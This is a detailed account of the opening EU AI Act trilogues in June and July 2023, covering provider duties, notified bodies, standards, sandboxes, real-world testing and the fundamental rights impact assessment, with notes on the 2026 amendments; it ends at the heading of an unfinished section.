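# The opening negotiations on the EU AI Act: the trilogues of 14 June and 18 July 2023

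## How the talks opened and what was put on the agenda

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets common rules across the member states on which AI systems companies may put on the market, what checks they must carry out first, and what organisations using those systems must do. Three institutions negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues: the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (made up of the member states' governments) and the European Commission (which proposes EU laws). The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, hours after Parliament had adopted its position, and the second on 18 July. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 25 September, the negotiators agreed at the second trilogue on some of the less controversial parts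 of the law and most of the chapter on support for innovation.

Trilogues have no detailed, uniform minutes. The EU's General Court criticised this in Case T-540/15, as Del Monte reports in *Understanding trilogue* (2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The evidence on these two meetings consists of Council notes, remarks by one of Parliament's negotiators, and press reports.

### The three texts

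All three institutions accepted the same basic design, in which obligations depend on risk. The Act bans some practices outright, as the technology lawyers' society SCL explains in *MEP committees adopt draft negotiating mandate for AI Act* (2023). Below the bans come high-risk AI systems, which the Act allows on the market only if they meet set requirements, because of what people use them for: recruitment, for instance, or running critical infrastructure. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes on sale it needs a conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outside body that it meets the requirements. The deployer, the person or body that uses the system in its work, has duties too. (The Commission and the Council wrote "user".)

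The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. Much of the later argument was about Annex I, which listed the techniques that count as AI, and Annex III, which listed the uses that make a system high-risk.

The Council unanimously adopted its version, the General Approach, on 6 December 2022. Its press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), set out the main changes, most of which narrowed the Commission's proposal or eased its requirements. The Council limited the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based methods, to leave out simpler software. It added a filter to keep systems unlikely to cause serious harm out of the high-risk category, and it excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act. It widened other parts of the proposal, for example by extending the ban on social scoring to private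 companies. It also wrote the first provisions on general-purpose AI systems, its term for systems that can serve many purposes, including high-risk ones.

Parliament needed another six months to agree its position. Its Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees adopted a draft on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported no further changes between the two votes. Parliament mostly extended the proposed rules, whereas the Council had mostly narrowed them. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, listed new bans on real-time facial recognition in public spaces, on predictive policing and on emotion recognition in law enforcement, workplaces and schools. Parliament also classed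 social media recommender systems as high-risk and wrote a new article for foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.

### How a compromise comes about

Parliament's team in a trilogue consists of a rapporteur, who leads the talks, the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee, who presides, and a shadow rapporteur from each political group that wants to take part. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The member state that holds the six-month Presidency negotiates for the Council. Sweden held the Presidency until 30 June 2023 and Spain from 1 July. The Commission is supposed to act as mediator and "honest broker", in the words of a European Parliament handbook (2020), while also defending its own proposal.

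Each side negotiates within a mandate, the position its institution has approved. Parliament's mandate was the text it adopted on 14 June, and the Council's was its General Approach. The Council Presidency could not concede parts of the General Approach without approval from the Permanent Representatives Committee, which is made up of the member states' ambassadors to the EU.

Article 16, point (j), of the draft illustrates the procedure. It requires a provider to show that its high-risk system meets the requirements when an authority asks. In the Commission's text, the request came from a "national competent authority", and the Council kept that wording. Parliament wanted a "reasoned request" from a "national supervisory authority".

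Such differences go first to a technical meeting, where staff from the three institutions draft compromises for the politicians to confirm. The staff work in the four-column document, a table with the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's texts in the first three columns and the draft agreement in the fourth. Every heading, paragraph and point has its own numbered row. In row 318, for point (j), the staff included Parliament's word "reasoned" in the draft and put Parliament's word "supervisory" in square brackets.

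The Presidency then shows the drafts to a working party of national officials, which for the AI Act is the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, and revises them in response to comments. Next it takes them to the ambassadors, who either confirm that a draft stays within the mandate or allow the Presidency to go beyond it. The politicians discuss the text at the trilogue, and Parliament's negotiators then report back to their committees. Any agreement is provisional until Parliament and the Council each formally vote to approve it. In practice the steps overlap. Del Monte describes technical, political and bilateral talks that run in parallel, sometimes simultaneously.

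The colours in the table show how close each row was to agreement. The Presidency explained them in a note of 10 July 2023 that prepared the second trilogue, also headed *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Green meant that the staff had provisionally agreed the wording. Yellow meant that they had done so but Parliament still had to make final checks, and the Presidency expected yellow rows to turn green before 18 July. Within these rows, square brackets or red marked words that the negotiators would adjust after settling a broader question about governance, foundation models and general-purpose AI systems, or exceptions for law enforcement. Row 318 was yellow, and its bracket presumably concerned governance, since the negotiators could not name the authority before deciding which authorities would supervise the Act.

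So a yellow row was much closer to agreement than one would expect from the colour. Colour keys differ between EU files. In *Recitals linked to Clusters I, II, III, IV and VI* (2020), a working table for a fund for aid outside the EU, yellow marked text the institutions had not yet agreed.

### The first trilogue, 14 June 2023

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the talks began on the evening of 14 June, after Parliament's vote. Sweden had sixteen days left in its Presidency of the Council. According to the single sentence on the meeting in the Council's note of 10 July, all three institutions outlined their priorities, and the technical level received a broad mandate to work on the entire proposal. The note gives no sign of a deal on any article. Ceraulo and Reis (2023) described the trilogue as a "handshake" meeting in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a newsletter from a digital-rights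 organisation.

The instruction to the staff was the useful part because it let the technical meetings start at once and continue through the change of Presidency, without confining them to particular chapters.

Meyer called it "extraordinary" for a first trilogue to follow directly on the plenary vote, and attributed this to political pressure to finish the law. According to an advertising-industry newsletter, the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 10 July 2023* (2023), Benifei also cited a shortage of time when he and Tudorache briefed the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees on 28 June. Benifei also stressed the need to prevent the creation of illegal content and to recognise how common AI-generated content had become. The briefing also covered Parliament's worries about mass surveillance and its bans on predictive policing and biometric categorisation. These may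 well be the priorities that Parliament's team had presented at the trilogue two weeks earlier, though the newsletter does not link them to that meeting. The priorities that the Council and the Commission presented are not on record.

This format is usual. The first trilogue on the 2026 amendments to the Act, on 26 March 2026, also came shortly after a vote in Parliament, and the negotiators there also stated their priorities and gave staff a broad mandate, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

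### Spain prepares the second meeting

By 19 June the date of the next trilogue was public. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) gave it as 18 July, and the Council's notes confirm that date. Some law-firm notes give 21 June or 23 July instead. But on 21 June Benifei was speaking at a conference in Brussels, where he named 18 July as the date of the coming negotiations, as Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*. Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) forecast 23 July, which was a Sunday.

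On 29 June, two days before taking over the Council presidency, Spain asked the other governments for their positions on four disputed subjects: the definition of an AI system, the classification of systems as high-risk, the list of high-risk uses, and the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study that Parliament wanted deployers to make before using a high-risk system. Spain also asked whether the Act was the right place for concepts such as democracy, the rule of law and sustainability, and whether to adopt Parliament's word "deployer". Luca Bertuzzi of the news site Euractiv reported on the options paper, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, summarised his report in its newsletter.

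Both the Council and Parliament had dropped the Commission's method of defining AI, under which the Commission could update the list of techniques in Annex I as technology changed. Each instead wrote its own definition into the articles. Parliament's definition followed the OECD's wording and covered machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The Council's required machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods. Spain set out three options: keep the Council's text, move towards Parliament's, or wait for the OECD, which was reviewing its own definition. According to Ceraulo and Reis, Spain thought Parliament's version too broad and other governments agreed, but a growing number preferred to leave the matter until September and see what the OECD did.

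Classification was harder because the institutions disagreed about who should decide whether a system was high-risk. In the Commission's proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The Council would treat such a system as high-risk only if its output played a significant part in a decision, and would let the Commission specify when an output was merely accessory. Parliament would have the provider judge first. A provider that saw no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would notify the authority, which could object. A provider that marketed a wrongly classified system risked a penalty.

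According to Bertuzzi and Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, Spain's options were to keep the Council's text, accept Parliament's, or take one of two middle courses: Parliament's self-assessment without the duty to notify, or self-assessment against binding criteria. Ceraulo and Reis wrote that most governments defended the Council's text, while others were willing to explore one of the middle courses. Consumer groups had already complained that Parliament's version let businesses decide for themselves whether the main rules applied to them. Binding criteria would at least give an authority something to check those decisions against. In September the Presidency returned to the idea, proposing that listed systems be high-risk by default, with an exception for providers whose self-assessment against three set criteria showed no significant risk.

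The list in Annex III began with eight categories. The Council and Parliament agreed that the Commission should be able to remove uses as well as add them, but they changed the list in different ways. The Council removed crime analytics, police detection of deepfakes, and travel document checks. It added critical digital infrastructure and the pricing of life and health insurance. Parliament added border surveillance, migration forecasting, systems meant to influence voters, and the recommender systems of very large online platforms. Press accounts of Spain's paper mention the list as a subject but give no options for it.

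The working party met all day on 5 July. Agence Europe had expected Spain to open with the definition and also raise classification. In its account five days later, the Presidency mentioned only that delegations gave first views on the topics planned for 18 July and commented on the drafts from the technical meetings. Two such meetings had taken place since 14 June, along with some informal contacts.

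### What was on the table for 18 July

The Presidency's note of 10 July divided the agenda in two. The first part consisted of articles on which the staff had already agreed and which the politicians only had to confirm:

- Articles 16 to 27, without 23a and 24, on the duties of providers and others who handle high-risk AI systems (16 to 24 in the adopted Act);
- Articles 30 to 39, on notified bodies, the organisations that member states approve to carry out conformity assessments, and on the authorities that approve them (28 to 39);
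- Articles 40 to 50, without 47, on standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration (largely 40 to 48).

The second part covered two subjects for political agreement. One was support for innovation, in Articles 53 to 55a (57 to 63), which deal mainly with regulatory sandboxes, where providers develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The other was the fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 29a (27).

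Three of the four subjects from Spain's June paper were missing from both parts of the agenda: the definition of AI (Article 3), classification (Articles 6 and 7) and the list of uses (Annex III). The Presidency gave no reason. A likely reason for leaving out the definition is the wish to wait for the OECD. For the other two, the split among the governments may have been enough, with less than two weeks between the working party and the trilogue. Classification and the list came up for agreement only at the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, and another Presidency note (Council of the EU, 2023) lists both again for 24 October. The definition was still not up for agreement at the third trilogue.

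In June, Agence Europe predicted that the first discussions would focus in particular on foundation models, and Benifei wanted to use the July meeting to press for early application of parts of the Act. The Presidency scheduled neither topic, and in its note it mentioned foundation models only as one of the larger questions underlying the text in square brackets.

The Presidency considered the green and yellow rows to be within the General Approach, so it asked the ambassadors only to confirm them at their meeting on 14 July. It wanted to move towards Parliament's position on the two political subjects, so it also asked for a revised mandate. The ambassadors granted this at the same meeting, according to the Council of the EU's September note. The Presidency had not had time to prepare a compromise text on either subject. For 18 July, it planned to agree the main elements and principles with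 Parliament and leave the drafting to the staff.

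## The articles settled on 18 July: company duties, inspection bodies and standards

The three bundles staff had prepared for confirmation cover most of what must happen before a high-risk AI system can go on sale. They set out what companies must do, who approves the outside inspectors, and which technical standards count as evidence of compliance.

These three bundles were almost certainly what the Council of the EU's September note calls the "less controversial" articles agreed on 18 July. The note does not list those articles, but its list of the next articles for confirmation runs from Article 8 to Article 85 and skips all three bundles. The wording discussed here is the draft agreement in the table that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 July. Parliament still had checks to make then, so the politicians may have confirmed slightly different wording on 18 July.

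### What companies must do

Article 16 lists the provider's duties. A provider must build the system to meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation and logs, put the system through a conformity assessment, register it, and attach the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Under Article 21 (Article 20 in the adopted Act), the provider must correct, withdraw or recall a system that later turns out to break the rules.

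Other companies in the supply chain have lighter duties. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it (Article 25, now 22). Importers must check that the provider has met its obligations before they import a system (Article 26, now 23). Distributors must check for the CE mark and the paperwork before they sell it (Article 27, now 24).

Parliament and the Council agreed on all of that but differed on how much responsibility one company should have for another's compliance. Parliament wanted importers to ensure that the provider had completed each step, while the Council wanted them only to verify it. The staff chose "verifying". For distributors, the staff took Parliament's wording, which in this case was more lenient. Under that wording, a distributor uses the information it already has to judge whether a system complies.

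In Article 21 the staff combined the two texts. They included Parliament's addition of disabling a system to the list of remedies, and the Council's request that providers work with the user who reported a problem to investigate its causes. In Article 23 (21), Parliament wanted deployers as well as providers to hand over documents to the authorities, but the staff left deployers out. They also dropped Parliament's rule that authorities must treat everything they receive as a trade secret, and kept an ordinary duty of confidentiality.

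Some apparent disagreements were only about where a rule should appear in the text. The Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted providers to keep their documentation for ten years. Parliament left that rule in Article 50, where the Commission had put it, and deleted Article 18. The Council put the rule in Article 18 and deleted Article 50, and the staff followed the Council.

The two articles missing from this bundle are related. Article 23a (25) was the Council's rule on when another company takes over a provider's duties, for instance by putting its own name on a system or substantially modifying it. Selling a general-purpose AI system as a high-risk one was another trigger, so the article could hardly be settled before the debate on such systems. Article 24, on manufacturers who build AI into their products, also had to wait because the Council had moved its content into Article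 23a.

### Articles 16 and 17, row by row

The Commission's list of duties for providers did not require them to put their name and address on the product. Parliament and the Council added this duty in almost the same words. The Council (row 309a) asked for the address at which the provider can be contacted, and Parliament (row 309b) asked for an address "and contact information". The staff used the Council's version and wrote in Parliament's row only that row 309a covered it.

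**Accessibility (row 318a).** Only Parliament's text included this duty. It required the system to comply with accessibility requirements but did not specify which ones. The staff accepted the duty and tied it to existing EU directives, including the 2019 directive on the accessibility of products and services. This made the duty much easier for the Council to accept, because the governments had already agreed to those rules.

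**Proof of compliance on request (row 318).** The staff accepted Parliament's word "reasoned", which obliges the authority to explain why it is asking, but put "supervisory" in brackets. The institutions disagreed about who would enforce the Act. Parliament wanted one national supervisory authority in each member state to take the lead. In its version of Article 47, for example, that authority replaces the market surveillance authority, the kind of body that already polices product safety. The Council preferred to let governments divide the work among several authorities.

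The draft therefore specified what a provider had to prove, but not which authority it had to prove it to. The same bracket appears in four other rows of the settled articles. In a fifth, on authorised representatives who resign, the staff left "national supervisory authority" without brackets, probably by mistake. The EU-level body was also undecided. Parliament wanted an AI Office and the Council wanted a board of member states' representatives, so the draft has "[AI Office]" in Article 23 and "AI [Board]" in Article 41.

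**Quality management (rows 320 to 335).** A quality management system is a company's written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Article 17 lists thirteen things the system must cover, including data management, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. Parliament had deleted the first item, a strategy for regulatory compliance, and the staff put it back.

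Many companies already have such a system, including makers of medical devices, who need one under the law on devices. Parliament and the Council both wanted to let companies add the AI parts to their existing system. Parliament put this permission in paragraph 1, and the Council put it in a new paragraph 2a. The staff used Parliament's version in the draft agreement and left out the Council's. For banks, the Commission had proposed that complying with their existing rules on internal governance would meet the whole duty. The Council extended this to other financial institutions, but excluded risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which banks and the other institutions would all have to set up under the AI Act. The staff used the Council's text for this provision.

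### Notified bodies and the authorities that approve them

Most providers of high-risk systems would not deal with a notified body. Under Article 43, a provider whose system falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, checks for itself that the system complies. Of the systems in Annex III, only the biometric ones in point 1 may need assessment by a notified body, but a provider that has fully applied the official standards can choose to do the check itself. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products requires.

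Articles 30 to 39 set out how an organisation becomes a notified body. Each member state names at least one notifying authority. An organisation such as a testing laboratory applies to that authority with a description of the work it wants to do and, if it has one, an accreditation certificate. The authority checks the application and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects in time, the laboratory can start work. The Commission had proposed one month for objections. Parliament and the Council had both cut this to two weeks for accredited applicants, so the only point left to negotiate was when the two weeks should begin.

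Parliament mostly wanted stricter rules for the inspection bodies, known as notified bodies, and the staff mostly accepted weaker versions of its requests. Parliament wanted to bar a notified body's employees from assessing a system if they had provided other services related to it to the same provider in the previous twelve months, and the staff shortened the period to six. Parliament also wanted notified bodies to meet the minimum cybersecurity rules for public administration, but the staff wrote "suitable cybersecurity requirements" instead. The staff accepted one request unchanged, for a public list of each body's subsidiaries.

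The Council's main contribution was to Article 36, which covers what happens when a notified body closes or loses its approval. A body that plans to close must give a year's notice. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months afterwards if another body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems they cover. The staff adopted nearly all of the Council's wording here.

### Standards, certificates and the CE mark

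The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption. Parliament gave the Commission two months after the Act's entry into force to request the standards, and the staff kept that deadline in the text.

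Article 41 covers what happens if no adequate standards are produced. The Commission had proposed that it could then write its own "common specifications", and could also do so whenever it considered existing standards insufficient. Neither Parliament nor the Council was willing to give it that much freedom. The staff's draft, which largely follows the Council, allows common specifications only if the Commission has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused the request or missed the deadline. The staff sided with Parliament in requiring providers that do not follow the specifications to justify their own solution as at least equivalent, a duty the Council had deleted.

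Article 44, on certificates, is the clearest compromise in the three bundles. The Commission and the Council wanted certificates from notified bodies to last up to five years, and Parliament wanted four. The staff settled on five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex II in the drafts, now Annex I) and four for the uses listed in Annex III. Parliament also obtained a digital CE mark for systems that exist only as software (Article 49, now 48). Another of its additions would require notified bodies to consider the needs of small companies when setting fees.

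The Council of the EU's heading for this bundle misleadingly includes "registration". The duty to register high-risk systems is in Article 51 (49), which the Presidency submitted for confirmation only at the third trilogue, in October.

### Why these parts went quickly

The usual explanation would be that the negotiators were working with familiar rules, because the Act follows the model of EU product-safety law. The table contains good evidence for this. The articles on accreditation and the CE mark refer to a 2008 regulation that applies to products in general. The Council's rules on closing a notified body closely match Article 46 of the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, including the one-year notice and the nine-month period. In one row, the notified body must even inform "the manufacturers", the term used in the law on devices, although the AI Act calls them providers.

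Both mandates also kept most of the Commission's structure. The three institutions' texts are identical or nearly identical on a notified body's internal organisation, impartiality and responsibility for subcontractors. Where Parliament or the Council deleted a whole article, it had usually put the same duty elsewhere.

Article 47 (46) also follows the product-safety model, but the staff could not settle it. This article lets an authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security. The law on medical devices has a similar exception. Parliament wanted a judicial authority to approve each case, while the Council wanted to let the police start using a system in an emergency without prior authorisation. This disagreement was about police powers, so the product-safety precedent did not help resolve it.

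A better explanation is that negotiators settled an article quickly if it followed the product-safety model and stayed clear of the disputes over supervision, policing and foundation models. The staff could choose such articles because their instructions covered the whole proposal, and with only two technical meetings before 10 July, they had good reason to start with the easy ones. The Presidency also did not have to ask the governments for new concessions on these articles, which helped.

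### What provisional agreement was worth

The main paragraph of Article 40 was green but incomplete. It applied to high-risk systems "[or general purpose AI/and foundation models]", which left open whether the standards would cover such models and what the Act would call them. Three rows of Article 41 were still red. They concerned Parliament's plans for specifications on energy use and on fundamental rights, and whom the Commission must consult.

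The negotiators could also change wording they had agreed, since nothing was final before the formal votes. A comparison with the Act as adopted in 2024 shows that they sometimes did.

| Draft of July 2023 | Adopted Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Article 16: proof on a reasoned request from a "[supervisory]" authority | A reasoned request from a "national competent authority" |
| Article 17: permission in paragraph 1 to use an existing quality management system | Permission kept, but in a separate paragraph close to the Council's text |
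| Article 25: authorised representative jointly liable with the provider for defective systems | No such clause |
| Article 33 (31): six-month gap between other services and an assessment | No fixed period; a general ban on consultancy and other conflicts of interest |
| Article 40: "[or general purpose AI/and foundation models]" | "General-purpose AI models" |
| Article 44: certificates last up to five or four years | Unchanged |

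The changes to Articles 16 and 40 are unsurprising because the brackets had marked those words as unfinished. The losses in Articles 25 and 33 are more surprising because both rows were green. The clause on joint liability came from the Council and referred to the 1985 product liability directive, whose number the staff had put in brackets. The EU was replacing that directive, and the new one itself makes authorised representatives liable, which is probably why the clause disappeared. The six-month rule had no brackets. Parliament had already come down from twelve months to six, but it ended up with a general rule that gave no number of months.

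The list of providers' duties, the approval of notified bodies and the role of standards all reached the adopted Act in recognisable form. The provisional agreement was therefore a good guide to the system as a whole, though less reliable on particular clauses.

### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of the duties on high-risk systems were to apply only from 2 August 2026, and those on AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed both dates. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new ones:

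- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning the uses listed in Annex III;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products.

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

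The postponement covers the company duties in Articles 16 to 27, the classification rules and the technical requirements. It does not cover the chapter on notified bodies, which has applied since August 2025. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attribute the postponement to delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states' delays in setting up their national authorities. These are largely the subjects of the bundles that the negotiators settled quickly in 2023. They agreed within a few weeks that standards would supply the detail, but writing those standards took far longer than the Act allowed. Article 41 was meant for this situation, but it did not help in time either.

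The amendments also try to relieve the shortage of inspectors. For 18 months, organisations that already inspect products under other EU safety laws may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products without separate approval under the AI Act. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system, which the 2024 Act allowed only for the smallest firms. Machinery moves largely out of the Act and into its own safety law.

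A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The postponement therefore also gives providers more time to bring systems to market under the old rules.

*EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* (Bracy) reports mixed reactions to the political deal in May. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, supported the later dates but called them the "bare minimum". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the deal took critical AI systems out of the rules and rolled back protections the EU had only just adopted.

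## The two political subjects: support for innovation and the fundamental rights impact assessment

The two political subjects went to the trilogue without a draft compromise. Nearly every row on sandboxes and testing was still marked red. On 14 July, the Presidency presented the ambassadors with a list of concessions it wanted to be free to make.

### Whether every country must run a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, the company and the supervising authority agree on a plan for a limited period of development and testing, and the authority explains what the Act requires. The company finds out early whether it has a problem, and officials learn about technology they will later have to police. Parliament and the Council both wanted to exempt participants from administrative fines if they kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants would still be liable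 for any damage they caused.

The Commission's proposal allowed but did not require national authorities to set up sandboxes. The Council kept them voluntary, while Parliament wanted at least one in every member state. Eight governments backed the voluntary version and some others preferred Parliament's, according to a report by Bertuzzi that the Future of Life Institute summarised in July.

The Council of the EU's note of 10 July gives no reasons for either position, but they are easy to guess. If sandboxes are optional, a start-up's access to one may depend on where it is based. A compulsory sandbox costs money and needs staff who understand both AI and the law, and a small country may have few such people. To address the second concern, the Presidency asked governments to accept a compulsory sandbox, provided that a country could share one with other member states or join one run by the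 Commission or the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

The two sides also disagreed about how to set the detailed rules on admission, procedure and participants' rights. Parliament wanted the Commission to adopt a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto. The Council wanted an implementing act, on which a committee of national officials votes. This would give the governments more say and Parliament less.

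The institutions disagreed less over Article 54 (Article 59 in the adopted Act). All three would let sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if the project served a public interest, such as health or the environment, and the data stayed in a separate, protected environment. Parliament wanted participants to use the data "solely" for developing and testing the system, while the Council also wanted to allow training. The adopted Act combines the two positions, allowing use "solely" for developing, training and testing.

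### What a company gains by taking part

Parliament wanted to give companies a reason to enter a sandbox. Under its text, authorities would have to presume that a system leaving a sandbox met the requirements they had assessed there. Article 40 gives the same presumption of conformity to systems built to official standards. The Council's General Approach offered only written proof of what the company had done in the sandbox and an exit report on the results.

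According to the Future of Life Institute, the Spanish Presidency was concerned that the presumption could cause authorities to lose control over the compliance process and could harm competition. The first concern seems well founded, because officials who had spent months helping a company would in effect be certifying their own advice. The concern about competition was presumably about companies that could not get a place and would have to prove compliance the ordinary way.

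On 10 July the Presidency nevertheless asked governments whether they could accept the presumption if the provider had to include the exit report in its declaration of conformity, the document in which it formally states that the system meets the rules. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies would then take the report into account. The Presidency also asked whether notified bodies might join the sandbox and assess the system there. That would have addressed the concern about control better than the exit report, because the usual inspectors would do their usual check at an earlier stage.

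### Testing outside a sandbox

On the third point, it was the Council that wanted something new. Its Articles 54a and 54b (60 and 61 in the adopted Act) let companies test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox before putting them on sale. A company could, for example, test recruitment software on real job applicants. (Parliament had used the number 54a for an unrelated article on socially and environmentally beneficial AI, which survives only as an encouragement in the adopted Act's recitals.)

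The Council attached conditions. The company had to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and could start if the authority did not object within 30 days. The test could last up to 12 months. The people involved had to give informed consent and could withdraw at any time, and the company had to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The police could test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test did not harm the person.

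Parliament's text had no such provision. Parliament probably objected that the Council's version allowed untested systems to be tried on the public with much less supervision than an authority provides in a sandbox. The Presidency's request fits that reading, since it asked governments to accept more control by national authorities and stricter conditions on personal data in return for keeping the testing.

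### What the negotiators settled on 18 July, and what followed

The Council's later notes record a compromise on most of the innovation chapter but do not list what it covered. It almost certainly did not cover testing outside sandboxes, because the Council's September note puts Articles 53 to 55 forward for confirmation in October but leaves out Articles 54a and 54b.

Even on sandboxes, the negotiators probably agreed only in principle in July. Benifei updated Parliament's Internal Market Committee on 19 September, and Agence Europe's headline, *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*, suggests that the negotiators still had work to do.

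The adopted Act makes sandboxes compulsory, as Parliament wanted. Each member state must have at least one, but may set it up jointly with others or join an existing one that covers its companies equally well. This is close to what the Presidency had proposed on 10 July. Parliament did not get the presumption of conformity. Authorities and notified bodies must take exit reports "positively into account", with a view to speeding up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent", but a company leaving a sandbox must still demonstrate conformity. The Council also got its implementing acts.

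Testing took until December. For the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, the Presidency drafted new safeguards, which the Council of the EU's October note sets out:

- The authority would have to approve the test, though silence would count as approval after 45 days.
- A test could last six months, with a further six if the provider notified the authority and explained why it needed them.
- Tests in policing, migration and border control, which the Council had exempted from registration, would go into a non-public part of the EU database.
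- People who withdrew could have their personal data deleted.
- Authorities could demand information and carry out unannounced inspections.

The first two changes were smaller than they look. The Council's original version already allowed a test to go ahead if the authority did not respond, so the change only gave an overstretched authority fifteen more days. The maximum length stayed at a year, but a company now had to justify the second six months. The rights to inspect a test and to have data deleted were more substantial.

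The fourth trilogue did not settle the question of testing, since the Council of the EU's November note lists it again for 6 December. By then the Presidency had added a safeguard requiring the provider to delete the data afterwards if the police tested a system without consent. The final deal allowed testing, and most of the safeguards are in the adopted Act, including the six-month limit, which can be extended by another six months. The period for tacit approval went back down to 30 days, but a country whose law does not recognise tacit approval can require explicit approval.

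### The 2026 changes to sandboxes and testing

The adopted Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. In the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, the Council wanted to move this deadline to 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Parliament objected that companies should have sandboxes well before they had to comply, according to the Council's note of 17 April 2026. The two institutions had still not agreed on a date after the second trilogue on the amendments, on 28 April.

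*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the deadline at 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline and four months earlier than the Council wanted. Companies can therefore count on only four months in a sandbox before the duties start, which is less time than a single real-world test may take.

The regulation also allows the AI Office, now part of the Commission, to open an EU-level sandbox. It covers the systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. Smaller companies get priority. In July 2023, the Presidency had suggested Commission-run sandboxes as a way for governments to meet their own duty to provide one. The EU-level sandbox has a different purpose, and member states must still provide their own.

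The Council's General Approach of December 2022 included real-world testing outside sandboxes, which Parliament left out of its own text. The 2024 Act allowed such testing only for the uses listed in Annex III. Its scope is now wider than the Council first proposed, as companies may also test AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For AI under a second group of product laws, including those on cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a leaves the choice to each member state, which must first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify it to the Commission. The new testing framework applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

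Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). On 9 September the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. The recommendation would not be binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

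### Parliament's impact assessment

Article 29a had no counterpart in the Council's text. Parliament wanted an assessment from every deployer of a system listed in Annex III, except those running critical infrastructure. Wolters Kluwer's blog post *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* reproduces the required contents. The deployer had to describe what it would use the system for, where and for how long, and identify the people likely to be affected. It had to check that the use was lawful, set out the foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and the environment, and separately assess risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups. It also needed a detailed plan to reduce the harms and arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress.

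Two further provisions made the duty demanding. The deployer had to notify the national supervisory authority and consult bodies representing the people affected, such as consumer protection agencies, which would have six weeks to reply. If the deployer could not find a way to reduce the risks, it was not allowed to use the system.

Public authorities also had to publish their results, as did "gatekeepers", the largest platforms under EU competition rules for digital markets. The text was unclear about whether other deployers had to do the same. It required some deployers to publish their data-protection assessment as an addendum to the fundamental rights assessment, and Wolters Kluwer took this to mean that other companies might have to publish both.

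The Presidency told the other governments on 10 July that it was willing to include the duty for the sake of an overall compromise, but in a much narrower form:

- Only public-sector bodies would have to make the assessment.
- They could skip anything that another legal duty already covered, such as the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
- Where the Act already gave the provider a duty on risk management, data quality or instructions for use, the deployer would only verify that the provider had met it, and then concentrate on the risks that remained.
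- The six-week consultation would be voluntary or disappear.

### The arguments over its scope

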